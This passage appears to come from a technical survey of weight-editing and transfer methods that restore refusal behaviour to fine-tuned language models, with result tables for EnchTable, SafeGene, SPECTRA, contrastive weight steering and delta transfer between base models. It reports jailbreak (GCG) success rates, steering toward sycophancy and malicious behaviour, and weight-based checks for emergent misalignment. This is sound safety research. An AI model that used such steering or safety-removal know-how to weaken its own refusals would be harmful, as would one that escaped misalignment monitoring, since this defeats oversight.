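A provider with many fine-tunes of one model would rather not work out a new repair for each. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes one safety delta, δ, for each architecture and adapts it to each fine-tune by formula. The delta is derived from an unsafe copy trained in linearized form, where the effects of weight changes add exactly. The method then makes two adjustments to δ.

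The first sets its overall size relative to the fine-tune's own delta τ:

α = β‖τ‖/‖δ‖, usually with β = 0.1.

If τ has length 20 and δ has length 5, then α is 0.4 and the scaled safety delta has length 2, a tenth of τ's. The second adjustment multiplies each layer's part of the correction by *e*^(−*s*), where *s* measures how far the main directions of the two deltas overlap in that layer. A layer with no overlap keeps all of it, and one with *s* = 0.7 keeps about half.

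The table compares this method, applied only to the attention layers, with the two older ones. The models are public fine-tunes, some of which may come from a base model with no refusal training. Each cell gives the average harmful-response rate on four sets of requests, followed by accuracy on mathematics in the second column and on programming in the others.

| Version | Llama-3, programming | Llama-3, mathematics | Qwen2.5, programming | Mistral, general |
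|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 80.2%, 67.4% | 47.1%, 59.7% | 32.4%, 68.3% | 64.8%, 40.6% |
| Safe LoRA | 4.8%, 53.7% | 57.6%, 3.0% | 57.5%, 0% | 80.1%, 31.7% |
| RESTA | 2.0%, 61.6% | 4.2%, 44.3% | 5.6%, 66.2% | 64.5%, 40.6% |
| EnchTable | 2.9%, 63.2% | 0.9%, 57.8% | 5.4%, 72.6% | 15.0%, 43.6% |

Safe LoRA ruined two of the four models, but it was designed for LoRA updates. When Wu and colleagues tested a LoRA fine-tune for programming, Safe LoRA did best of the three methods, lowering the harmful-response rate from 27.3% to 2.7% while reducing accuracy by 1.5 points. RESTA had no effect on that model, and it raised a Llama-3 medical model's harmful-response rate on one set of questions from 11.8% to 42.5%.

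EnchTable is also sensitive to how strongly the safety delta is applied. For the Llama-3 programming model, the harmful-response rate was below that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct only when β was between about 0.10 and 0.14. The rate rose again above 0.12, so adding more of the safety delta past that point made the model less safe. Without the two adjustments, the linearized delta had almost no effect on safety or accuracy, presumably because it was too small. If so, the size formula mattered mainly because it strengthened the delta, although Wu and colleagues present the formula as a way to limit interference.

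In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) attach a LoRA adapter to a weakened copy of a safe model and train the adapter until the copy behaves like the original again. They keep the adapter only in the roughly 70% of layers that respond most to harmful requests relative to harmless ones. They then attach it unchanged to other fine-tunes of the same model, using a few examples for each fine-tune to set one number per layer that controls the strength of that layer's correction.

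Across five models and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the average harmful-response rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the adapter lowered it to 28.4%. Average task accuracy stayed at 90.1%. The benefit ranged from 21.5 points for the smallest Qwen model to 4.4 for Llama-3-8B.

Most of the improvement comes from the adapter itself. On one safety test with Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter lowered the rate from 49.6% to 36.0% with every strength fixed at 1, and setting the strengths from examples lowered it only slightly further, to 34.6%. This is encouraging for reuse within a model family, but Wang and colleagues built a separate adapter for each model and did not try transferring one to a new version of the base model.

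### Writing the parent's refusal direction into the fine-tune

The methods so far, apart from plain averaging, need an unaligned checkpoint or a deliberately unsafe copy. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* introduces SPECTRA, which needs neither and involves no training. It takes the parent's refusal direction *d* and writes it into the attention and feed-forward output matrices of the layer where the fine-tune's own refusal direction lies:

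*W*′ = *W* + *a* *d* *d*ᵀΠ*W*.

This is the strengthening edit for refusal directions with an added matrix Π, which keeps only the main directions of the layer's outputs on harmful requests. It changes an output *y* to *y* + *a*(*d*ᵀΠ*y*)*d*. Suppose *d* = (0.6, 0.8), *a* = 0.5, and Π keeps only the first coordinate. An output of (2, 0) on a harmful request moves 0.6 along *d*. An output of (0, 2) on a harmless request stays the same, but without Π it would move 0.8 along *d*.

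The table shows the results for five public fine-tunes. The attack is GCG.

| Model | Harmful responses under attack | Harmful responses in its own field | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
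| Gemma-2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

Scores on medical questions did not change, and the other specialist scores changed by at most about three points. The Gemma finance model lost up to five points on general tests. The edit did little to restore safety in the Llama finance model, which still answered 47% of the requests when attacked.

The parent's direction worked better than the fine-tune's own because of Π. At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, the filtered push along the parent's direction was much stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while the push along the fine-tune's own direction was only slightly stronger for harmful requests. Fine-tuning had damaged both directions about equally. In the Llama medical model, the edited layer wrote about a quarter less along each direction than it did in the parent. Almost none of this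 loss came from that layer's own weights. Earlier layers were no longer sending it the same signal, so the edit compensates for damage elsewhere in the network.

### Contrastive weight steering

A safety delta made from one unsafe copy also contains whatever else that copy learned, such as the length and style of the answers. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger's contrastive weight steering, introduced in 2025, removes much of this by training two copies in opposite directions:

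1. Choose a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
2. Ask the model simple questions with a system prompt that calls for the trait, and again with one that calls for its opposite. Save both sets of answers.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, without the system prompts. Call the results θ₊ and θ₋.
4. Compute *w* = θ₊ − θ₋.
5. Add *kw* to the original model or to one of its fine-tunes. A positive *k* strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

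Both copies start from the same weights θ₀, so *w* is also the difference between their deltas. Suppose training towards refusal changes two weights by (2, 3) and training against it changes them by (−1, 3), where the second weight controls the style of the answers. Then *w* is (3, 0), and the change in style cancels. How well such changes cancel depends on how closely the two datasets match. If the refusals are all short and the other answers all long, *w* will contain a preference for short answers.

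Fierro and Roger used LoRA for both copies and compared weight steering with activation steering. On sycophancy tests that differed substantially from the training questions, weight steering generalized better, especially in changing the substance of an answer and not just its tone. When they steered models towards malicious behaviour, activation steering produced more answers than weight steering did in which the conclusion contradicted the written reasoning before it.

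One of their experiments tested repair directly. They trained a model to answer school mathematics problems and never refuse them. They then tried to restore its refusals using only a narrow set of blatantly harmful requests, and tested it on harmful requests worded like school mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals on these, while activation steering built from the same data did not. Mixing the refusal data into the original fine-tuning also generalized surprisingly well, so a developer who still controls the training run has a simpler option.

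The vector can also monitor training. If τ is the delta of a new fine-tune, its cosine similarity with *w* shows whether training moved the model towards or away from the trait:

cos(τ, *w*) = τ·*w* / (‖τ‖‖*w*‖).

With *w* = (3, 0) from the refusal example, a fine-tune that changed the weights by (−2, 1) has a cosine of −0.89 with *w*, a warning that the model has moved away from refusal. Fierro and Roger built vectors for malicious behaviour and compared them with the weight changes from fine-tuning on datasets that do and don't cause emergent misalignment. The cosine separated the two kinds of dataset, with a few exceptions. The check didn't require finding a prompt on which the model misbehaves, so it could be useful when nobody knows which prompts to try.

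It is still a single number that depends on the examples used to produce *w*. Ma and colleagues' check for unsafe parents also compared weight changes with a known unsafe direction, and it missed a model that had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. A contrastive vector could similarly miss misalignment that is unlike its training examples, or that arises only while the model reasons about a task.

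*C-ΔΘ* (2026) compared weight steering with its own method, which edits only selected parts of the network, after adjusting both to refuse harmful requests equally often. In almost every case, weight steering refused significantly more harmless requests. However, the two copies in this test learned only from standard phrases of refusal or compliance, so the vector may reflect a tendency to use those phrases more than a judgement about requests.

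### What each method requires

The table compares the methods by what they add and what a developer needs besides the fine-tuned model. If a method needs an unsafe copy, the developer has to make it.

| Method | What it adds | Other models needed | Safety data needed | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | part of the way back to the parent | safe parent | none | one strength |
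| RESTA | aligned model minus unsafe copy | aligned model, unsafe copy | yes | one strength |
| Safe LoRA | nothing; it projects the update | aligned and unaligned checkpoints | none | which layers to project |
| MergeAlign | instruct model minus base | base and instruct models | none | none in its basic form |
| SafeMERGE | layers from a safety-trained adapter | aligned and unaligned checkpoints | yes | which layers, and the mixing weight |
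| LSSF | main directions of a safety delta | aligned model, unsafe copy | yes | strength and number of directions |
| EnchTable | rescaled safety delta | aligned model, unsafe copy, pretrained model | yes | strength and share of directions compared |
| SafeGene | reusable safety adapter | safe model, unsafe copy | yes, with some for each fine-tune | share of layers; it learns the strengths |
| SPECTRA | parent's refusal direction | safe parent | harmful and harmless prompts | strength and number of directions |
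| Contrastive weight steering | difference between two opposite fine-tunes | both fine-tunes | examples of both behaviours | one strength |

A developer who has only the safe parent can start with averaging, which takes almost no compute. If a method has an adjustable strength, the developer also needs safety tests to choose it well, even if the method itself uses no safety data. EnchTable works well only within a narrow range of strengths, and RESTA's results vary widely between models, so a strength taken from a paper may not work on another fine-tune.

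### Over-refusal, judges and later training

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on most of these safety tests. The task scores partly guard against this, but sorting news articles or solving equations is so unlike answering a harmful request that a model could do it well and still refuse innocent questions about medicines or computer security. SPECTRA measured refusals of harmless requests for its own method and others. SafeMERGE raised these refusals by 15.0 points on average, and the rank-one edit of Abu Shairah and colleagues raised them by 7.5. The comparison doesn't report how much safety each method gained at those settings, so it can't rank them fairly, but it suggests that some of SafeMERGE's improvement comes from refusing more requests of every kind.

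The measured size of a repair also depends heavily on the judge. Wang and colleagues' main judge rated 42.9% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models' answers as harmful before the repair and 32.5% after it. A second judge, used on a sample of the same requests, rated 3.3% of answers as harmful before the repair (80 of 2,400) and 0.5% after it (11 of 2,400). The rate fell under both judges, but the main judge's rates were more than ten times as high as the second judge's.

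Most of the models had between 1.5 and 9 billion weights, and most tests measured only whether a model answers harmful requests. One exploratory experiment tested for bad medical advice instead. It ran a misaligned Qwen model alongside its parent and replaced the outputs of 17 of the model's 784 attention heads with the parent's. Safe answers to 36 medical questions rose from 3 to 27, compared with 30 for the parent, and unsafe ones fell from 29 to 1.

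The reverse transfer largely failed. Adding to the parent a direction that separated the two models lowered its safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, but a random direction of the same size lowered them to 12, and only two answers became clearly unsafe. This might mean that restoring a behaviour the frozen weights still support is easier than installing a new one. But the two tests used different operations, and nobody tried copying the 17 heads into the parent. The repair also changed activations, not weights, so it needs both models in memory until someone finds an equivalent weight edit.

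Brief retraining is an alternative to editing weights. Guo and colleagues brought harmful responses back to zero with a short fine-tuning run on only ten safety examples. A weight edit is worth using if it preserves more of the task skill, causes fewer needless refusals or avoids a training run, but few of these papers compare it with such brief retraining.

None of the repair experiments fine-tuned the repaired model again. Glass and colleagues found that a behaviour can revert while the edit that changed it stays in the weights, so checking that a repair is still present would not show that it still works. A developer who often updates a model would have to repeat the safety tests after every update, and probably the repair too. Reusable modules suit that routine best because most of the work of making them happens only once.

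## Can a safety update be moved to a new base model?

Developers also replace the base model itself, and a new base comes without refusal training. Repeating post-training is expensive, and a smaller developer may not have the data for it. The obvious shortcut is to reuse the change that post-training made to the old base:

new base + (old instruct model − old base).

In the invented family of five, post-training raised one weight from 1.00 to 1.40. If a new version of Base has 0.90 there, adding the same 0.40 gives 1.30. This addition is possible whenever the weight matrices have the same shapes, but it reproduces the old behaviour only if the new base responds to weight changes much as the old one did. That is less likely the further apart the two bases are.

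### A base with further pretraining

The mildest way to change a base model is to continue its pretraining on new text. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a Llama 2 base with 13 billion weights on another 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then added the "chat vector", their name for the delta between the original base and Llama-2-chat.

In one safety test, the models continued about 2,200 passages in Chinese, more than half of them chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text. An automatic classifier scored their continuations.

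| Model | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|
| Base with Chinese pretraining | 8% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on Chinese instructions | 4% |
| Base with Chinese pretraining, plus the chat vector | 1% |
| Llama-2-chat with Chinese pretraining | 4% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on Chinese instructions | 3% |

The third and fourth models both combine chat training with Chinese pretraining, but in different orders. Pretraining the chat model on Chinese probably weakened some of what it had learned in chat training, much as harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Adding the chat delta after the Chinese pretraining leaves the delta intact.

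The second test used 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven areas of risk. The model with Chinese pretraining and instruction tuning gave unsafe answers 21% of the time on average. Replacing the instruction tuning with the chat vector lowered this to 6%, and using both lowered it to 3%. Most of the improvement was in a few areas, such as insults, where the rate was 66% with instruction tuning alone and 13.5% with the chat vector alone. On physical harm, the chat vector alone did slightly worse than instruction tuning alone, at 5.5% against 1.5%.

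Adding the chat vector also caused some unwanted answers in English. Only 63% of the model's answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese, and only 21% were for another Chinese version of Llama. Halving the vector's strength fixed the language in the second model, but raised its unsafe answers from under 1% to 16%. Fine-tuning the second model on Chinese instructions before adding half the vector gave Chinese answers that were almost always safe. However, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers only 1.7% of the time even without the vector.

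New vocabulary is another obstacle. A Chinese version of Mistral had a different vocabulary size from the original, so Huang and colleagues left the embeddings and the output layer out of the delta.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, repeated the idea with Llama 3.1. They continued the base's pretraining on a document about an unfamiliar subject, then added the official instruct delta. The resulting 8-billion-weight model correctly answered 77% of questions about the document, while the official instruct model got none right. The new model followed instructions slightly better than the official one (73.9 against 71.5 on IFEval, a test with automatically checkable instructions) but was worse at using software tools (56.5 against 67.9). Their main experiments measured capability, not safety.

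### A new version of the same model

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested the more common case, in which a developer releases a new version. They added the instruct delta from Llama 3.0 8B to the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 delta | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
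| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |

The new model follows instructions better than the official Llama 3.1 Instruct, without any further training. In the other four tests, its scores are close to those of Llama 3.0 Instruct. The delta supplies the old post-training, so the new model lacks the large gains in mathematics that Meta achieved with its newer post-training. The transfer also works in reverse. Adding the 3.1 delta to the Llama 3.0 base raised its competition mathematics score to 44.7, compared with 28.8 for Llama 3.0 Instruct. If safety behaves similarly, a developer who adds an old delta to a new base model should expect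 the old model's refusal behavior, including any weakness to jailbreaks.

The result also suggests that the two Llama bases share much of their training, because plain addition usually fails between separately trained models. Cao and colleagues found that the instruct deltas of the two versions point in similar directions. They repeated the transfer on models with 70 billion weights and reached about 95% of the official instruct model's average performance. Scaling the delta to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal size made little difference to most scores.

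They also propose predicting the result by taking the new base's score and adding the old instruct model's gain over the old base. Across more than 500 measurements for each model size, this rule explained over 99% of the variation. Much of that variation probably comes from some tests being easier than others, so the rule can be far off on a single test. For the smaller model on IFEval, it predicts 32.3 + 66.2 − 40.0 = 58.5, but the actual score was 72.3.

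### How far apart can the two bases be?

Lin and colleagues studied distance under controlled conditions by treating five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B as five versions of a model. Three came from the first stage, at 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps, and two came from a short second stage with more mathematics and science, at 6,000 and 12,000 steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, computed the five deltas, and added each delta at full strength to the other checkpoints.

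The table shows GSM8K accuracy for the last three checkpoints. Bold figures are for a checkpoint with its own delta added, which is the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

| Source of the delta | Added to end of stage 1 | Added to middle of stage 2 | Added to final base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delta | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Early stage 1 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Middle of stage 1 | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
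| End of stage 1 | **60.4** | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Middle of stage 2 | 22.6 | **75.7** | 77.1 |
| Final base | 24.0 | 72.9 | **75.5** |

The final base scores 65.5 without a delta. Adding a delta from the nearby second-stage checkpoint raises this to 77.1, slightly above the base's score after its own fine-tuning. A delta from the end of the first stage raises it to 70.3, while one from early in that stage lowers it to 19.6. An outdated delta can therefore sharply lower the score, even when both checkpoints come from a single training run.

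Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by linear connectivity. They say deltas transfer well when a straight line of low loss connects the two checkpoints, but they inferred this from the accuracies and did not measure loss barriers. The first-order argument for adding deltas suggests a more direct condition, that the two checkpoints have similar Jacobians. A low barrier makes similar Jacobians more plausible but doesn't guarantee them, because the final base plus a delta from the other checkpoint does not lie on the line between the two bases.

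Distance can't be the whole explanation either, because the distance between two checkpoints is the same in both directions, but transfer can work in only one. The delta from the end of the first stage improves the final base by 4.8 points, but the final base's delta doesn't improve the checkpoint at the end of the first stage.

The second explanation is that a stronger base makes better use of a transferred delta. Even the best foreign delta left each first-stage checkpoint more than 20 points below its own fine-tuned version. With the best foreign delta, the second-stage checkpoints came within 3 points of their own fine-tuned versions or beat them. The model had already learned a lot of mathematics in the second stage, so the later deltas may mostly refine abilities that the earlier checkpoints lacked.

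But the two strongest checkpoints are also only 6,000 steps apart, while the first-stage checkpoints are about 300,000 steps apart, so the experiment can't separate the effects of strength and closeness. A strong base can also be harmed by a bad delta. The delta from early in the first stage lowered the final base's score by 46 points, but raised the score of the much weaker checkpoint at the end of that stage by 8.

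The content of the delta also affects how well it transfers. Lin and colleagues added the full instruct delta of the released OLMo 2 model to the checkpoint at the end of the first stage. IFEval rose from 15.7 to 68.3, as large a gain as the official model made over its base, and GSM8K rose from 24.4 to 40.2. The narrow mathematics delta from the final base had not helped this checkpoint. A much earlier checkpoint, which scored no better than chance on general knowledge, gained almost nothing from the instruct delta.

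Further training can make up for a failed transfer. Fine-tuning on the mathematics data raised the score of the final base with the early delta from 19.6 to 78.6, compared with 75.5 for the base fine-tuned without the delta. This comparison slightly favours the transfer, because the delta already reflects earlier training on the same data.

### The missing test of refusals

The Llama experiments moved the whole instruct delta, which includes refusal training, so the new models presumably refuse some harmful requests, but neither Lin and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report how many. No known study directly tests refusals after a transfer between versions. *Chat Vector* comes closest, but it transferred to a further-pretrained copy of the original base, and it measured toxic and unsafe text without counting refusals separately.

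A good score for following instructions is a poor substitute for a safety test. In Hu and colleagues' merges, a Gemma instruct model lost most of its gain in toxicity safety but still followed instructions almost as well. An imperfect transfer between versions might do similar damage, and IFEval would hardly show it. Cao and colleagues found flat scores at different strengths, but these don't show whether safety also held steady. Halving the chat vector made one Chinese model far less safe.

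The experiment would be easy to run, because all the Llama weights involved are public. It would compare the new base plus the old delta with both official instruct models on harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous. If refusals were weaker, a short round of safety training might restore them, as it did for Guo and colleagues after a brief fine-tune. Nobody seems to have tried this after a transfer.

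Transfers of narrower deltas need the same test. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added that delta to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which raised the latter's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2. The resulting model keeps Meta's newer refusal training, but the Turkish delta could still weaken its refusals, as a delta from harmless data sometimes does in an ordinary merge.

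### Separately pretrained models

A delta from one base usually changes the wrong weights in a base from a separate pretraining run. In the earlier two-unit example, networks *A* and *B* have output weights (2, −3) and (−3, 2). Suppose fine-tuning *A* raises its first output weight by 0.5, which strengthens its response to positive inputs. Adding the delta (0.5, 0) to *B* gives (−2.5, 2), which changes the response to negative inputs instead. Reordering the delta to (0, 0.5) gives (−3, 2.5), as intended.

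Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, apply this idea to transformers with a method called TransFusion:

1. Pair the attention heads of the two bases by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices. These describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, and they don't depend on the order of its rows or columns.
2. Within each pair of heads, match the individual units. Match the feed-forward units as well.
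3. Adjust the connections that skip past each layer, so that the vectors being added have the same order.
4. Apply the resulting reordering to the delta and add it to the new base.

The method uses no data, and the same matching works for every delta made from the old base. The researchers tested it on two CLIP models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. The last column gives the change in accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic images unrelated to the tasks, after plain addition and after TransFusion.

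| Task | New base | Plain addition | TransFusion | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 49.0% | −7.6 points | +5.0 | −16.2, −0.1 |
| Textures | 47.5% | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1, −0.1 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4% | −5.4 | +1.1 | −0.7, −0.4 |
| House numbers | 46.0% | −22.0 | +3.6 | −16.5, −0.5 |

Reordering the delta prevents most of the damage but transfers little of the skill. The original fine-tuned models scored well above 95% on three of these tasks. Choosing the delta's strength separately for each layer, using ten labelled examples per class, raised the gains to between 1 and 11 points.

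Large language models would probably be harder, since reordering units did little for the Pythia models that Li and Shen aligned.

GradFix, introduced by Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, does not try to align the models. It uses a few labelled examples to decide which parts of the delta to keep:

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the new base's loss, without training the model.
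2. For each weight, take a vote among the examples on whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss.
3. Keep the entries of the delta that agree with the vote and set the rest to zero.
4. Scale what remains and add it to the new base.

Suppose the delta is (0.4, −0.3, 0.2) and the gradient is (−1, −2, 0.5). To first order, adding the whole delta changes the loss by −0.4 + 0.6 + 0.1 = +0.3, so the model gets worse. Only the first entry moves its weight in a direction that lowers the loss. Keeping that entry alone gives (0.4, 0, 0) and a change of −0.4. In general, if *g* is the gradient, τ the delta and α the strength, the first-order change is

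−α Σ |*g*ᵢ||τᵢ|, summed over the entries kept.

This can't be positive, so a small enough step never raises the loss, provided the vote gets the signs right.

With one example per class, GradFix raised a CLIP model's average over five tasks from 54.4% to 64.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached 59.9%, TransFusion 55.7% and plain addition 54.8%. Full fine-tuning reached 94.7%. Plain addition did less damage here than in the TransFusion experiments, probably because the researchers tuned its strength. With 50 examples per class, GradFix raised the average of T5, a small language model, on five text classification tasks from 43.5% to 58.5%. Full fine-tuning reached 89.4%.

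It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the old delta. In one variant, the researchers kept the size of every entry in the old delta but took its sign from the vote. This discarded all the old signs, yet the average was almost the same, at 64.2%. The new model's gradients seem to supply the direction of the change, while the old delta seems to contribute mainly the step sizes. A test with random step sizes would help show how much the old sizes matter.

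Both methods have been tested only on classification, so the results don't show whether they can transfer refusal behavior. To use GradFix for safety, a developer would need examples of harmful requests paired with good refusals. The natural comparison would be a short training run on the same examples.

### Mapping activations instead of weights

Models of different sizes or architectures have weight matrices of different shapes, so nobody can add one model's delta to the other directly. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that their activations may still be related by a simple map:

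larger model's activation ≈ *W* × smaller model's activation + *b*.

If a map *Wx + b* converts a smaller model's activations into a larger model's, a steering direction *d* in the smaller model becomes *Wd* in the larger one. The offset *b* cancels because a direction is a difference between two activations. Researchers tested this by moving steering vectors from small language models to large ones.

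*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) applied such maps to safety in models that use software tools. A model can refuse a request in words and still issue the harmful command, so the researchers counted the commands that models issued. They found a direction associated with unsafe commands in a smaller model, then ran that model and a larger one on the same harmless inputs and fitted *W* to the pairs of activations. They then subtracted the mapped direction from the larger model's activations while it ran.

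A direction from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama-3.1 reduced unsafe commands in Llama-3.1-70B by 35 percentage points. In Ministral-3-14B, unsafe commands fell by 8 points. Random directions of the same strength changed the rates by less than 2 points, and accuracy on legitimate tool use changed by less than 3 points. The measured reduction in the Llama model ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge model. Fitting the map required no harmful requests, but choosing the direction's strength did. The edit was temporary, although a developer could in principle make a fixed shift permanent by adding it to a layer as a bias.

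*Command-V* (2025) offers the nearest direct test for refusal. It describes training an adapter that makes Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuse jailbreaks, then using both models' activations to port the adapter to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The larger model's harmful-response rate fell from 36.9% to 20.4%. With an adapter trained directly on the larger model, the rate ended at 28.6%, although an intermediate checkpoint had reached 21.1%. The larger model already had refusal training, so the experiment strengthened existing refusals rather than adding them to a new base model.

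Both models in each pair come from the same family, either Llama or Ministral. They may have similar training data and post-training, which would make a simple map easier to find. So the results don't establish that a learned map can carry refusals between families, such as from a Llama model to a Qwen model.

A developer can avoid mapping the models' internals by combining their outputs. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes an aligned model's scores for possible next tokens into those of another model, even if their vocabularies differ. Over five pairs of models, refusals on one set of harmful requests rose from 38% to 92%. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, much of the gain came from the search procedure, which raised refusals even when the helper model was unaligned. Using an aligned helper added about 25 points. Llama-3.1-8B also refused more harmless requests, with refusals rising from 6% to 40% on one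 test. The safety never becomes part of the new model's weights, so the aligned model has to run alongside it for every answer.
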